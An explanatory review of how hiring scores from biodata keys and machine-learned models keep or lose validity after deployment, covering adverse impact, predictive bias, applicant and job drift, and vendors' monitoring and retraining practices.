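# Monitoring hiring scores after deployment: validity, bias and retraining when applicants and occupations change

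## What a hiring score predicts and what can change after deployment

A hiring score is a number that estimates how well an applicant would perform in a job or how long they would stay. The scoring model is the fixed rule that turns an applicant's answers, application or test behaviour into that number. Some models are weighted sums that a psychologist worked out with ordinary statistics. Others come from machine learning, in which software searches data on past applicants and employees for patterns that predict success. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview and hire, and they often buy the models from outside vendors.

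The market for AI personnel tools is large, but research on machine-learned hiring scores is recent. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) cites one count of more than 250 such tools and an average of more than 100 candidates per job posting, which partly explains the demand. *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* (Campion, 2025) dates the first study of these scores in the field's leading journals to 2016 and counts nearly 20 since.

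A developer tests a scoring model on people who applied for certain jobs in certain years. Employers then use it on later applicants, sometimes for many years. Over that time, the average age of applicants shifts, more women or more migrants apply, the vendor signs up clients in new industries, and the jobs themselves change. Campion lists such changes among the field's technical problems because they may make a score less predictive.

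### One applicant, from application to performance rating

Suppose Dana applies in March for a job in an insurer's call centre. Fabris and colleagues divide algorithmic hiring into four stages (sourcing, screening, selection and evaluation), and Dana's data pass through all of them.

Sourcing happens before Dana does anything. A job platform's recommendation algorithm shows the vacancy to Dana but not to others with similar skills. So the applicant pool, meaning the people who apply for a given job in a given period, depends partly on software the insurer does not control.

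At the screening stage Dana fills in a questionnaire about work history and records answers to a few questions on video. The vendor's software transcribes the recording and reduces everything to numbers: say, months of customer-service experience (x₁), number of previous employers (x₂) and a measure of how clearly the recorded answers deal with a customer's complaint (x₃). A simple scoring model then computes

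S = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The vendor fixed the weights, w₀ to w₃, when it built the model. A machine-learned model may replace this sum with several hundred decision trees, but it is usually also fixed after deployment, so the same answers give the same score. Dana scores 71. The insurer set its cutoff at 65, so Dana's application goes to a recruiter, while an applicant who scores 64 is rejected.

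A recruiter makes the selection. After seeing Dana's score of 71, the recruiter interviews Dana and makes an offer. Another applicant with the same score interviews badly and gets no offer, so the people hired differ from the people who passed the cutoff.

In December Dana's supervisor gives her a rating of 4 out of 5. The insurer now has something to check the score against, but only for the people it hired. The applicant who scored 64 will never get a rating there, which makes it harder to find out later whether the score works. Dana's rating may also go back to the vendor as data for the next version of the model. Fabris and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop, in which evaluation influences who keeps a job, and time in the job is a common target for the algorithms that source and screen the next applicants.

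### What counts as prediction

The criterion is the outcome that a score should predict. The usual criteria are supervisor ratings, measured output and staying in the job. These are different outcomes, so a model that predicts who will stay two years may not predict who will be good with angry customers.

Validity is how well the evidence supports using a score to predict the criterion. Psychologists often summarise it with the validity coefficient, the correlation between score and criterion. The coefficient is 0 when the score has no linear relationship with the criterion and 1 when it predicts the criterion perfectly. They also accept evidence of content validity, which compares what the model scores with what the job requires. For example, a simulated customer call resembles the work in a customer service job.

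Validity coefficients in hiring are modest. Campion puts validity in the machine-learning studies at about the level of mental ability tests, which is 0.20 uncorrected and 0.40 corrected. The correction usually adjusts for noisy ratings and for range restriction, which means that the employees in a study have a smaller spread of scores than the applicants did because the employer already turned away the low scorers. Range restriction lowers the correlation even where the underlying relation is the same.

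If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, an applicant from the top half of the scores has about a 56% chance of being in the top half of the ratings when the correlation is 0.20, and about a 63% chance when it is 0.40, compared with 50% if the scores predicted nothing. This advantage is useful across thousands of hires, but it is small enough that a score can lose much of its validity before anyone in the call centre notices.

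Campion reports that machine-learned scores correlate with human raters' scores about as well as human raters' scores correlate with each other, at roughly 0.60. This is good evidence that software can replace a rater, but not that its scores predict job performance, since the rater may be wrong too. Personality scores drawn from applicants' text or video are the clearest case. Researchers have matched them to self-report questionnaires but have not yet shown that they predict performance.

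The criterion has faults of its own. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), teaching material from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, warns that supervisors' ratings depend on whether they like the employee, what they expected of the employee's qualifications and whether the two share an ethnicity. Fabris and colleagues add that where personal relations with managers influence ratings, and few managers come from a minority, minority employees may get lower ratings for the same work. A model that accurately predicts skewed ratings will reproduce the skew, and its validity coefficient will not reveal the problem. Campion argues that machine learning is incapable of human raters' subjectivity and bias, but this is right only about consistency, because a model treats identical answers identically.

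### Adverse impact and predictive bias

Two quite different findings go under the name of bias in hiring, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating them as one.

Adverse impact is measured by comparing groups' selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who pass a given stage, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women clear the insurer's cutoff, the impact ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, the usual US standard (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), a ratio below 0.8 for any race, sex or ethnic group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule's legal standing is now in doubt, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* explains. The rule also does not mention age, so an employer that checks only the groups it names would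 miss a falling pass rate among older applicants.

Analysts usually want the gap to be statistically significant as well. If 60 of 100 people in one group pass and 42 of 100 in the other, the gap is significant, because chance alone would produce one that large only about one time in a hundred. If 3 of 5 men and 2 of 5 women pass, the ratio is even lower, at 0.67, but one more woman passing would make the rates equal.

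A hiring score has predictive bias if it systematically over- or under-predicts one group's performance. To check for this, an analyst compares the later performance of people from different groups who received the same score.

In a hypothetical example of how the two can differ, two employers hire everyone who applies, as an experiment, and only afterwards check who would have passed the cutoff. Low scorers therefore have ratings too.

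| | Would pass, group A | Would pass, group B | Impact ratio | Mean rating above cutoff (A / B) | Mean rating below cutoff (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 3.0 / 3.0 |
| Second employer | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 | 4.0 / 4.4 | 3.0 / 3.4 |

At the first employer, the score has strong adverse impact but, at this level of detail, no predictive bias. Group B passes half as often as the other group, yet people on the same side of the cutoff get equally good ratings whichever group they belong to. Whether the employer should use the score depends on how much the job needs what the score measures, and whether another method would work as well with a smaller gap in pass rates.

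At the second employer the selection rates are identical, so checking only those rates would not reveal a problem. A single prediction fitted to both groups together would be 4.2 above the cutoff and 3.2 below it, which is 0.2 too high for group A and 0.2 too low for group B. Members of group B have to be better than members of group A to get the same score, and more of them would be selected if the prediction were accurate.

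These comparisons assume that the ratings are accurate. Suppose that supervisors at the first employer rate group B 0.4 points too low. Then group B's real performance is 4.4 for people above the cutoff and 3.4 for those below it, so the score under-predicts their performance in the same way as at the second employer, but the ratings don't show it. More data on scores and ratings would not reveal the problem. The employer would need another measure of the work, such as the share of calls that settled the customer's problem.

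Campion finds that almost all the published studies looked at subgroup differences, and that machine learning did not increase adverse impact in them and perhaps reduced it slightly. This is encouraging about the models as built, but the results describe the applicants studied, and a selection rate depends on the applicants as much as on the model.

### Five things that can change

Here x stands for an applicant's characteristics and y for the criterion. A developer's data reflect P(x), how common each set of characteristics is in the pool, and P(y|x), the performance that tends to go with those characteristics. The scoring model is a function f that turns x into a score. Any of these can change after deployment.

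The groups who apply can change. When the call centre allows work from home, people in their fifties, disabled people and carers who could not have commuted begin to apply. The scoring model has not changed, but it is now scoring kinds of applicants that its developer had seen few examples of.

The mix of jobs and industries can also change. A vendor validates its score on retail cashiers, then sells it to hospitals for admissions clerks, and after three years most of the applicants it scores are applying to hospitals. The code is again the same. The score may have predicted well for cashiers and poorly for clerks throughout. If so, its overall validity declines even though nothing has changed within either job, which makes the decline easy to misread.

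The level and spread of applicants' qualifications can change while the groups, the jobs and the model stay the same. For example, when a rival insurer closes its call centre, several hundred experienced agents apply at once. Far more people clear a cutoff of 65 than the recruiters can interview, and the applicants are more alike than before, so the score separates them less well.

These are all forms of population drift, a change over time in who applies or in which jobs the model scores for. A change in who applies alters P(x). Relation change, which machine-learning researchers call concept drift, alters P(y|x), so the same characteristics predict performance differently even though the model's code has not changed. The insurer might give routine calls to a chatbot and leave disputes to its staff, in which case speed would stop predicting good ratings. The relation can also change while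 the job stays the same, if the evidence about applicants becomes less informative. Campion warns that candidates could use large language models to generate any written material they submit. A clear written answer to a question about a difficult customer is weaker evidence of the applicant's own writing once anyone can have software write it.

Finally, the model or the vendor's software can change. The vendor may retrain the model, which means re-estimating it on newer data, or replace a component. A replaced component is harder to notice. If a new transcription program handles regional accents worse than the old one, Dana's x₃ and score change even though the weights w₀ to w₃ stay the same. An employer that asked only whether the scoring formula had changed would correctly be told that it had not. Fabris and colleagues list biases in external tools of this sort among the sources of unfairness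 in hiring systems.

In practice, these changes happen together. Working from home brings in new applicants and also changes the job, since there is no colleague at the next desk to ask. An employer whose average score drops by five points cannot tell from the drop alone which of these changes caused it.

### Emergent bias

The idea that a system can become biased without anyone altering it predates machine-learned hiring. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum set it out in their 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*, which counts a system as biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A lender's program that turns down people who rarely pay their bills is not biased by this definition, because it discriminates systematically but not unfairly.

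Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted such biases by where they come from. Preexisting bias exists before the system does, in society, institutions or the attitudes of the people who build it. In hiring, the skewed supervisor rating is an obvious way for it to enter the system. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools or from forcing human qualities into a form that a computer can handle. One of their examples was a database for matching organ donors with patients, which gives an advantage to patients shown on the first screen. A hiring equivalent would be a program that transcribes some accents badly.

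Emergent bias arises while a system is in use, because its users or their circumstances have changed since it was designed. Society may have learned something that the design does not take into account, or the people using the system may differ in skills or values from those the designers had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum's most relevant example for hiring is the US programme that matches new doctors with hospitals. Its early algorithm worked poorly for married couples who wanted posts near each other. This hardly mattered while few couples applied, but it became a bias once husbands and wives were both attending medical school.

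The same could happen at the call centre. Suppose its model deducts points for gaps in employment. When the vendor built it, few applicants had gaps, and those who did tended to quit early. Then the insurer starts to recruit parents returning to work. Their gaps don't predict quitting, but the model still deducts points for them, and the selection rate for women falls. If the women who miss the cutoff would have stayed as long as the men who pass it, the unchanged model now shows both adverse impact and predictive bias. A new difference in selection rates would not be enough to establish bias under Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition, which also requires the difference to be unfair.

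The bias was arguably there from the start, in the assumption that an employment gap signals unreliability, and the new applicants only exposed it. For someone deciding what to do, it matters more that a check before launch would have found little, because there were too few returning parents to check. Retraining on recent data could remove the outdated deduction for gaps, but it could also bring in preexisting bias if the recent ratings come from supervisors who mark returning parents down.

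One response is to build scores on characteristics that matter for a job year after year, and to revalidate them occasionally by checking with new data whether the existing scores still predict the criterion. Another is to monitor applicants and outcomes continuously and retrain the model regularly. A third is to have outsiders, rather than the employer or the vendor, audit who gets hired.

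## The case that a well-built score stays valid for years

Many personnel psychologists expect a carefully built score to keep predicting job performance for years, across employers and kinds of applicants, with only occasional revalidation. They base this on validity generalisation, the finding that a score which predicts performance in one workplace usually predicts it about as well in others where people do similar work.

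From the late 1970s, Frank Schmidt, John Hunter and others argued that most of the variation in a test's validity between employers came from the studies and very little from the workplaces. They were disputing an older view, situational specificity, which holds that validity depends on the employer, so each employer has to run its own study. That view seemed plausible because a test might have a validity of 0.45 at one company and 0.10 at the next, with no obvious difference between the jobs.

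The argument extends by analogy from differences between employers to changes over time. A steelworks and a bank probably differ more from each other than either will change in five years. If a score is valid in both, five years of ordinary change in one of them shouldn't reduce the score's validity there by much.

### Why validity seems to vary more than it does

Small samples cause much of the variation in measured validity. A correlation r calculated from N people has a standard error of roughly (1 − r²)/√(N − 1). Suppose the true validity is 0.30 everywhere and each employer studies 50 employees. The standard error is then 0.91/7 = 0.13, and 95% of the employers will find a coefficient between about 0.05 and 0.55.

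Unreliable performance ratings add to the variation. Two supervisors often disagree about the same employee, and this noise lowers any correlation with their ratings. The observed coefficient is the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability, so a true validity of 0.36 appears as 0.30 where reliability is 0.69 and as 0.23 where it is 0.40. Range restriction also differs between employers, depending on how selectively they hire.

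Analysts therefore correct each study for noisy ratings and range restriction, measure how much the corrected coefficients differ, and subtract the variation that sampling error would produce. The remaining variation is an estimate of the real differences between workplaces. This estimate is probably too high, because analysts cannot correct for every fault in every study.

This makes local monitoring difficult. Suppose the insurer from the earlier example gets ratings for 100 new call-centre staff a year. Even if validity holds steady at 0.30, chance will move the yearly coefficient between about 0.12 and 0.48. A fall from 0.40 to 0.20 would alarm the insurer but would be very weak evidence of a real decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 0.30 to 0.20, the insurer would need about 1,400 rated employees in each of the two periods. On this view, an employer is better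 off relying on evidence pooled from many workplaces and checking that its own job is still the kind that evidence covers. However, a small local study also can't rule out a real decline.

### A 41-item key in 79 organisations

*Biographical Data in Employment Selection* (Rothstein, Erwin and colleagues, 1990) reported the first large test of validity generalisation outside ability testing. The test used biodata, which are multiple-choice questions about a person's background, habits and view of themselves. A scoring key gives points for the answers that good performers tend to choose. Earlier reviewers had put the average validity of biodata at about 0.37, not far below that of ability tests, but many psychologists believed that a key worked only in the company where it was built.

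Rothstein and colleagues suspected that the way scoring keys are usually built limits where they work. A developer who picks items using data from one company cannot tell which of them work only there. They examined the Supervisory Profile Record, a questionnaire for first-line supervisors that was built with data from many employers. Its developers gave 128 biographical items to successive consortia, groups of employers that joined the research at different times. They kept an item after the first round only if it was related to performance ratings at the 10% significance level in at least four of six overlapping analyses and they could explain the relation in terms of the job. They revised the key as more consortia joined and finally kept only the 41 items that worked in all five. By then they had data on 10,697 supervisors in 39 organisations.

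Repeated testing screens out nearly all worthless items. Such an item has about one chance in ten of passing a single test at the 10% level, but only about one in 100,000 of passing five independent ones. The items are ordinary questions, such as whether the respondent is more of a talker or a listener, and how closely they like their boss to supervise them.

The researchers then applied the unchanged key to 11,332 supervisors in 79 organisations, in industries including steel, banking and food processing. The two samples were not completely separate, because 940 of these supervisors came from a consortium whose other members had helped to build the key. Two people who knew each supervisor's work rated it, once for specific duties and once for the abilities the job requires.

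For the ability ratings, the observed correlation averaged 0.30 across organisations. The two raters' combined judgement had an average reliability of 0.69, and correcting for this raises the correlation to 0.36 (0.30/√0.69). Range restriction hardly mattered, since the supervisors' scores varied about as much as those of 17,962 recent candidates for promotion.

Across organisations the corrected coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.126, of which sampling error alone would produce 0.095. Subtracting the variances leaves √(0.126² − 0.095²), or about 0.08, for real differences between employers. If true validities follow a bell curve with that spread around 0.36, then 90% of them lie above 0.26. Psychologists call this threshold the 90% credibility value. Rothstein and colleagues repeated the analysis for different groups of supervisors:

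| Validity for ability ratings, compared across | Number of coefficients | Mean observed | Mean corrected | 90% credibility value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 79 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Racial and ethnic groups | 13 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Men and women | 10 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Levels of education | 7 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Years of age | 43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Years of supervisory experience | 22 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

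These results are strong evidence that a biodata key can work for more than one employer. The evidence is a little weaker for the duty ratings, where the corrected average validity across organisations was 0.34 but the credibility value was only 0.20, so roughly one employer in ten might get a validity below 0.20. The jobs were also very similar. The developers compared what the work required in different organisations and found correlations above 0.90, so the study is evidence about one occupation in many places.

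The figures for men and women are less reassuring than they look because the study had too few women to rule out a gap in validity. The sample was about 91% men and 93% white, and an average weighted by sample size mostly reflects the majority. In the comparison by sex, the estimated real variation in validity had a standard deviation of 0.033. If all of that variation were between men and women, their validities would differ by about 0.12, more than a third of the average. The study does not establish such a gap, but an employer whose applicants are now half women would want to know whether one exists.

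Rothstein and colleagues collected their data from 1974 to 1985 and report substantial validity up to 11 years after the first data collection. In their discussion, they call this indirect evidence because they had not directly examined stability over time. In their closing summary, they describe the validity as temporally stable without that qualification. The earlier wording is better because the final key dates from 1980, so it was about five years old when the last data came in, and the researchers give no coefficients by year that would show whether validity declined.

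### Keys that lost their validity

However, many biodata keys have lost validity over time. Rothstein and colleagues themselves call this decay a common finding that forces developers to rekey, or retrain, the score. In *Scoring the Biographical Information Blank*, Telonson, Alexander and Barrett cite two early reports of declining validity: a 1960 study by Dunnette and colleagues of turnover among women in office jobs, and a 1962 report by Wernimont. Telonson and colleagues do not repeat the coefficients, so their account shows that the problem was known by then but not how large it was. In 1977 Thayer listed changes in the job itself among the factors that alter a key's validity. By 1984 Hunter and Hunter, who were otherwise impressed by biodata, had concluded that keys did not transfer from one setting to another.

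*The use of biodata for employee selection* (Breaugh, 2009) describes a ten-item key from 1933 for selecting life insurance agents. Brown tested it in 1978 on agents hired between 1969 and 1971, when the key was more than 35 years old, and it still predicted who would stay and perform well. *A Brief Review of Biodata History, Research, and Applications* (Farmer, 2007) reports that Brown found little loss of predictive power. However, a key can still predict, but much less well than before, and neither review gives the old and new coefficients side by side.

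Some of the drops in validity that researchers recorded as decay may instead have come from overfitting when the score was built. Breaugh recounts a 1993 study in which Stokes and colleagues built a 13-item scoring key to predict which sales staff would leave within a year. Its validity was 0.40 among the employees they used to build it and 0.22 among other employees from the same group. The difference was not due to time passing. The key had fitted some chance patterns in the first set of people, as happens with any key whose developers choose from a large pool of items. Anyone who had recorded 0.40 at launch and 0.22 a few years later would have reported that the key was ageing.

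Telonson and colleagues provide an extreme case, with 370 possible answers to score and only 38 sales representatives with performance data to build the keys on. The keys they derived from the sales figures did no better than chance among the remaining 92 representatives. They also tried a key that weighted answers few applicants chose, counting each for or against the applicant according to what it implied about selling. That key beat chance over five consecutive half-year periods, although its correlation with sales was only 0.17. In *Biodata*, van Rijn (1992) puts the sample needed to build and test a key at 400 to 1,000 people.

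Fitting a key to chance patterns explains why its validity drops when it is first used on new people. It can't explain a continuing decline across later groups, which requires a change in the jobs, the applicants or what applicants know about the test.

An employer could also mistake a different kind of decay for an outdated scoring key. Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe (1996), in *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting*, found much evidence that ability tests predict performance less well as the time between the test and the performance grows, though some researchers doubt it. Even if a person's score becomes less predictive with age, the test may work as well as ever on this year's applicants. An insurer that compared recent hires' first ratings with earlier hires' fourth-year ratings would confuse the two kinds of decay. It should compare each year's hires after the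 same time in the job.

### What makes a key last

To reconcile the two records, Rothstein and colleagues propose that large samples, repeated testing and items with a rationale may protect a key against both differences between employers and the passage of time, because both protections depend on discarding whatever holds only in one place or period. Keys that a developer built quickly from one company's data would then be the ones that lose validity.

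*Generalizable Biographical Data Validity Can Be Achieved Without Multi-Organizational Development and Keying* (Carlson, Scullen and colleagues, 1999) tested part of this proposal using the Manager Profile Record, a 196-item questionnaire that grew out of research at Standard Oil of New Jersey. The original data came from 443 managers at that firm, all white men. As with the supervisors' key, an item needed both a statistical relation to success and an explanation that made sense.

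The criterion was how far managers had risen, measured by salary or job level, allowing for their years of work experience. The key came from one oil company, where its validity was 0.52 in a further sample of 1,745 managers. Carlson and colleagues then applied it to 7,334 managers in 24 other organisations, about half of them in banking. The key lost very little validity, averaging 0.48, or 0.53 after correction, with a 90% credibility value of 0.47.

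So a key doesn't need data from many employers in order to travel. Carlson and colleagues suggest four conditions that help:

- a sound reason to expect the score to work elsewhere
- a valid and reliable criterion
- evidence and an explanation for each item
- a large enough sample

Carlson and colleagues think that care over the other three conditions may have made up for the modest sample in this case. This is plausible, and Farmer cites several studies in which items written to test a specific hypothesis were more likely to predict. But Carlson and colleagues had no purely statistical key from the same data to compare with theirs over time, so it is hard to know which condition was responsible for the result.

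They go further than Rothstein and colleagues by testing for change over time. They correlated the year each organisation's study began with the validity observed there, and the correlation was 0.14. Decay would have produced a negative correlation, so they conclude that the key was not losing validity. With only 24 organisations, though, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.51, so a moderate decline could easily have gone unnoticed.

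Carlson and colleagues also found a gap between men and women of a kind that the supervisors' study could have missed. Corrected validity was 0.53 for men and 0.35 for women. They attribute this to the criterion, and they may be right. The women in these firms had risen much less than the men, averaging −0.56 against 0.17 on a standardised scale, and if a firm promotes hardly any women, their standing will vary too little for a score to predict much. Whatever the cause, an employer that used this key while the share of women among its managers grew could have seen overall validity fall, even though the key had not changed and may have worked as well as before for both sexes.

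These two studies are not fully independent. Schmidt, Rothstein and Frank Erwin co-wrote both, and Erwin worked for Richardson, Bellows, Henry & Company, the firm behind both questionnaires. Results from more than 18,000 people shouldn't be dismissed for this reason, but a test by researchers with no stake in the product would be valuable.

### Employees and applicants

A more serious limit is that both studies tested people who already had the job. Applicants have much more to gain from flattering answers than employees do. Rothstein and colleagues could answer the objection that supervisors learn the right answers at work, because validity for the ability ratings was 0.31 even among supervisors with three years' experience or less. They had no data to answer the objection about flattering answers, and they ask for research that compares employees and applicants on the same questionnaire.

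Breaugh collects the available evidence. In a 1996 analysis of 165 biodata studies, Bliesener found an average validity of 0.35 for current employees, 0.29 for applicants whose scores were not used in hiring, and 0.21 for applicants whose scores were used. Some of the drop from 0.29 to 0.21 must be due to range restriction. A 2006 study of call centres, close to the insurer's situation, found 0.27 for employees and 0.18 for applicants. The lowest validity was 0.08, which Stokes and colleagues found when they applied a key built on employees to applicants for the same sales job. A key they built on the applicants had no items in common with it.

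Carlson and colleagues expect a smaller loss for their own key. The 1,745 managers in the original firm had answered early in their careers, before anyone knew how far they would rise, and validity was as high for them as in the later studies. But those managers, too, were already employees. More than 15,000 applicants have since taken the questionnaire, scoring an average of 22.1, against 18.7 for the employees in the study. Carlson and colleagues allow that the applicants may have made their answers look better, or may really have been better. A vendor that switched its baseline from employees to applicants would see that 3.4-point difference as a change in the pool.

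A durable score may also predict less well. Bliesener's average validity was 0.33 for keys built for the setting of the study and 0.22 for standard keys used across organisations. Part of that gap may arise because the studies covered different jobs and people. Van Rijn also notes that developers who keep only questions whose link to the job they can explain sometimes discard the ones that predict best. An employer might reasonably prefer a lower validity that lasts to a higher one that needs constant upkeep, but the choice depends on how fast a key built for its own setting would lose validity, and few employers have measured that.

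### Models that score text and behaviour

Breaugh attributes the stability of the old scoring keys to generic questions and to jobs that had not changed greatly. A machine-learned model that scores interview answers may have neither advantage. It can use thousands of features of an applicant's words, too many for a developer to write a rationale for each. Vendors also change the questions, partly because applicants share them with one another, so the model's inputs are less stable than a fixed set of 41 multiple-choice items.

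Koenig, Tonidandel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, tested what happens when the questions change. They had 7,017 answers from applicants to more than 50 organisations. Four of the seven questions came from simulated work exercises and three from video interviews, and all were meant to measure how well a person serves customers. Trained experts scored the answers, and the researchers then trained RoBERTa, a language model with about 124 million parameters, to reproduce those scores.

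The model's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.75 on average when it trained and tested on answers to the same question. The average fell to 0.47 when it trained only on other questions of the same type, and to 0.35 when it trained on the other type. The researchers treat 0.60 as the level a model needs for practical use. The size of the drop varied widely by question. For one, the correlation fell only from 0.79 to 0.70, while for another it fell from 0.82 to 0.14, even though all seven were supposed to measure the same thing. Experts who had compared the questions beforehand correctly picked out these two as the extremes among the work exercises.

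Drawing on broad samples, as the biodata researchers advised, did not help much here. Training on all six other questions gave an average of 0.46, no better than training on the similar ones alone. Including some answers to the new question helped far more. With 800 training answers to questions of the same type, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.65 when a quarter or a third of those answers came from the new question.

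These correlations measure agreement with experts, so they don't show whether the model predicted job performance less accurately on the new questions. Koenig and colleagues also didn't test the model over time. Language models have since grown far larger, and newer ones may transfer more easily to unfamiliar questions. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a text model is as durable as a short biodata key just because both are said to measure the same quality.

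A vendor could test for durability in much the same way as the developers of the supervisors' key did. It could hold back whole employers and the most recent years when it trains the model, then check the finished scores against performance in the held-back data, rather than justify thousands of features one at a time. Large vendors have enough clients to do this. But RoBERTa dates only from 2019, so no score built on it can yet have been tested over nearly as long a period as the 1933 key that the insurance industry tested.

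## The case for continuous monitoring and regular retraining

Vendors of machine-learned scores tend to expect a score to get worse over time, because a model's weights stay fixed after training while applicants, jobs and ways of doing business keep changing. They think revalidation every few years comes too late, and would rather monitor models continuously and retrain them regularly.

The case for continuous monitoring and regular retraining is stronger now than it would have been in the 1980s. The supervisors' key consisted of fixed questions that meant much the same in 1985 as in 1974. A model that scores free text depends on how applicants write and speak, which can change within months. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so a validation study from 2021 could not test whether answers written with its help reduce validity. Campion treats this as an open question.

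### How a fixed model falls behind

SHL, which sells tests and AI-scored interviews to employers, set out the argument in a 2023 blog post that names three causes of decay.

One reason to monitor and retrain a model is that the mix of applicants changes. More women now apply for technology jobs once held mostly by men, and SHL argues that a model trained mainly on men could not evaluate skilled women accurately. A model from a country where most people finish college may also overlook equally able applicants from places where college is harder to get into.

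The second example is more convincing. Where nearly everyone who could do the job has a degree, not having one may predict poor performance, and the model learns to deduct points for it. The same deduction penalises able applicants in places where few people can afford college. The example about women doesn't give a similar reason for the model to fail. If the same answers go with the same performance in both sexes, a model trained on men will score women accurately too.

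The next cause SHL gives is a change in the work. Its example is sales, where many models still give high scores for assertiveness and persistence, although the job increasingly requires data analysis and skill with customer-management software. A good talker may score well without being able to do the technical part.

The last cause is a mismatch between training data and real use. The developer's sample may have been small or unrepresentative, or real résumés may be messier than the ones in it, with gaps, overlapping jobs or keywords hidden in white text on a white background, which software can read but recruiters can't see. Most of these problems are present at launch, so monitoring that compares this month with launch would miss them. Retraining on more data could fix them, so a better score after retraining doesn't prove that the old score had got worse.

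### SHL's timetable

SHL describes a routine with four intervals:

| How often | What happens |
|---|---|
| Weekly | Automated reports flag changes in scores and in the features the model uses |
| Monthly | SHL compares adverse impact and other fairness measures across sex, race and age groups |
| Quarterly | Engineers and psychologists review the training data and the accuracy figures |
| Yearly | An outside auditor tests for bias, and SHL retrains the model with the customer on a larger, newer dataset |

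The weekly reports use statistical tests to measure how far the distribution of scores has moved, and people then decide whether to act. For new training data, two experts rate each answer independently and a third settles disagreements. A quality team reviews the retrained model before it scores applicants.

Suppose the insurer in the earlier example starts allowing work from home in April, and people in their fifties begin to apply to its call centre. A weekly report could show the shift in scores by May, and a monthly check could show whether older applicants pass less often. At the next quarterly review, a psychologist could ask whether the job itself has changed. The yearly refresh would then include some of the new applicants' answers. An insurer that revalidates only every five years might not look at any of this until long after the older applicants had stopped applying.

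However, none of the listed checks compares scores with later job performance. SHL trains its models to match experts' ratings of applicants' answers, so its accuracy figures presumably measure agreement with those experts. If sales work shifts from persuasion to data analysis, the model's scores can still match the experts' ratings of persuasiveness, even though persuasiveness matters less to the job. Retraining on new ratings wouldn't help unless psychologists first changed what the experts look for. SHL does track whether previously useful patterns remain useful, but it doesn't say what outcome it tests them against. As described, the routine is better suited to changes in applicants than to changes in jobs.

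The yearly audit may also be slow to catch a change because it can pool several years of data. SHL reports that one audit of its coding test used data from March 2020 to May 2024. If a group's impact ratio were 0.90 for three years and 0.70 in the fourth, with similar numbers of applicants each year, the pooled ratio would be about 0.85, still above the four-fifths threshold.

SHL's later documents are vaguer about timing. SHL's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2024) promises ongoing monitoring for validity and fairness, but says responsibility for maintenance and for deciding when to retrain is still under assessment. Early the next year, SHL (2025) said it was working on regular audits of its AI systems with customers and outside experts. A white paper, SHL's *AI in Talent Assessment*, mentions only that expert raters periodically audit the datasets. The most recent document, SHL's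 *Best Practices for the Ethical and Effective Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that changes in the economy, the candidate pool or the job may affect scores, and advises that developers can build in ways to flag bias or poor performance.

None of the four repeats the 2023 timetable. SHL may still follow it, since a company policy and general advice have other purposes, but a customer counting on a yearly refresh should get it written into the contract.

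### What other vendors publish

Hirevue, whose software scores recorded interviews, is more cautious about retraining. Its 2026 guide for employers sets no fixed interval but lists reasons for an update, such as new job requirements, new validation evidence or a problem found through monitoring. Hirevue consults the customer before changing any model that affects scores. It also monitors whether score distributions depart from the expected bell curve, and acknowledges that such a shift can come from the model or from a change in applicants.

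Hirevue's checks for adverse impact depend on the employer supplying demographic data and having enough applicants. Four years earlier, Hirevue (2022) promised, without those conditions, to continually monitor the real-world impact on key groups and make any changes needed to keep scores fair. The newer wording is weaker but probably more accurate, because a vendor can't compare pass rates for groups it has no data on.

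Hirevue also publishes some figures that employers can use. Its interview scores correlate with expert raters' scores at 0.69 on average, across 99,411 answers, and only 15% of the people in its latest rating study were over 40. An insurer with half its applicants over 40 would therefore have reason to ask whether the correlation holds for older applicants. But 0.69 is a single average, and Hirevue's guide does not show whether it has changed over time.

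In *Responsible AI*, Eightfold, whose software matches people to jobs, makes much the same argument as SHL but puts more emphasis on fairness. It warns that a model that treats groups equally at launch can stop doing so without anyone noticing. Engineers watch a live dashboard, and alarms go off when a measure crosses a set threshold. Eightfold expects the distribution of match scores to stay stable, and it regularly tests its models on "golden datasets", collections of cases that people have curated and keep adding to.

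The older cases in such a collection are good for catching a faulty component. If a new transcription program mishears some accents, for example, the same recordings get different scores. But the older cases can't show that applicants have changed, so Eightfold depends on the cases it adds to detect that. It doesn't publish its alarm thresholds, how often the alarms have gone off, or a timetable for retraining.

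Pymetrics publishes an even narrower commitment in *Understanding Your Assessment*, a short summary for applicants. An independent firm, BABL AI, audits the company's assessment for bias every year to comply with New York City law. The audit checks how often different groups pass, so it provides no evidence about whether the score still predicts performance.

### What researchers and professional standards ask for

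Researchers outside the vendors also worry about decay. *Pitfalls of Machine Learning-Based Personnel Selection* (Goretzko and Israel, 2021) lists changing data conditions as one of five major challenges for these models, along with defining a valid criterion, being open about data and decisions, fairness, and evaluating performance properly. Campion cites this paper to support the warning that validity may fall over time, so the two are not independent findings. Campion's summary of the published studies includes no measured decline in a working model, possibly only because hardly anyone has followed a model for long.

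Professional standards matter more for retraining than for monitoring. Under SIOP's 2018 principles for selection procedures, which SHL quotes, an algorithm's score used to select people is a predictor like any other, so the developer has to show that it is valid. A retrained model produces a new score, which by the same reasoning needs its own evidence of validity.

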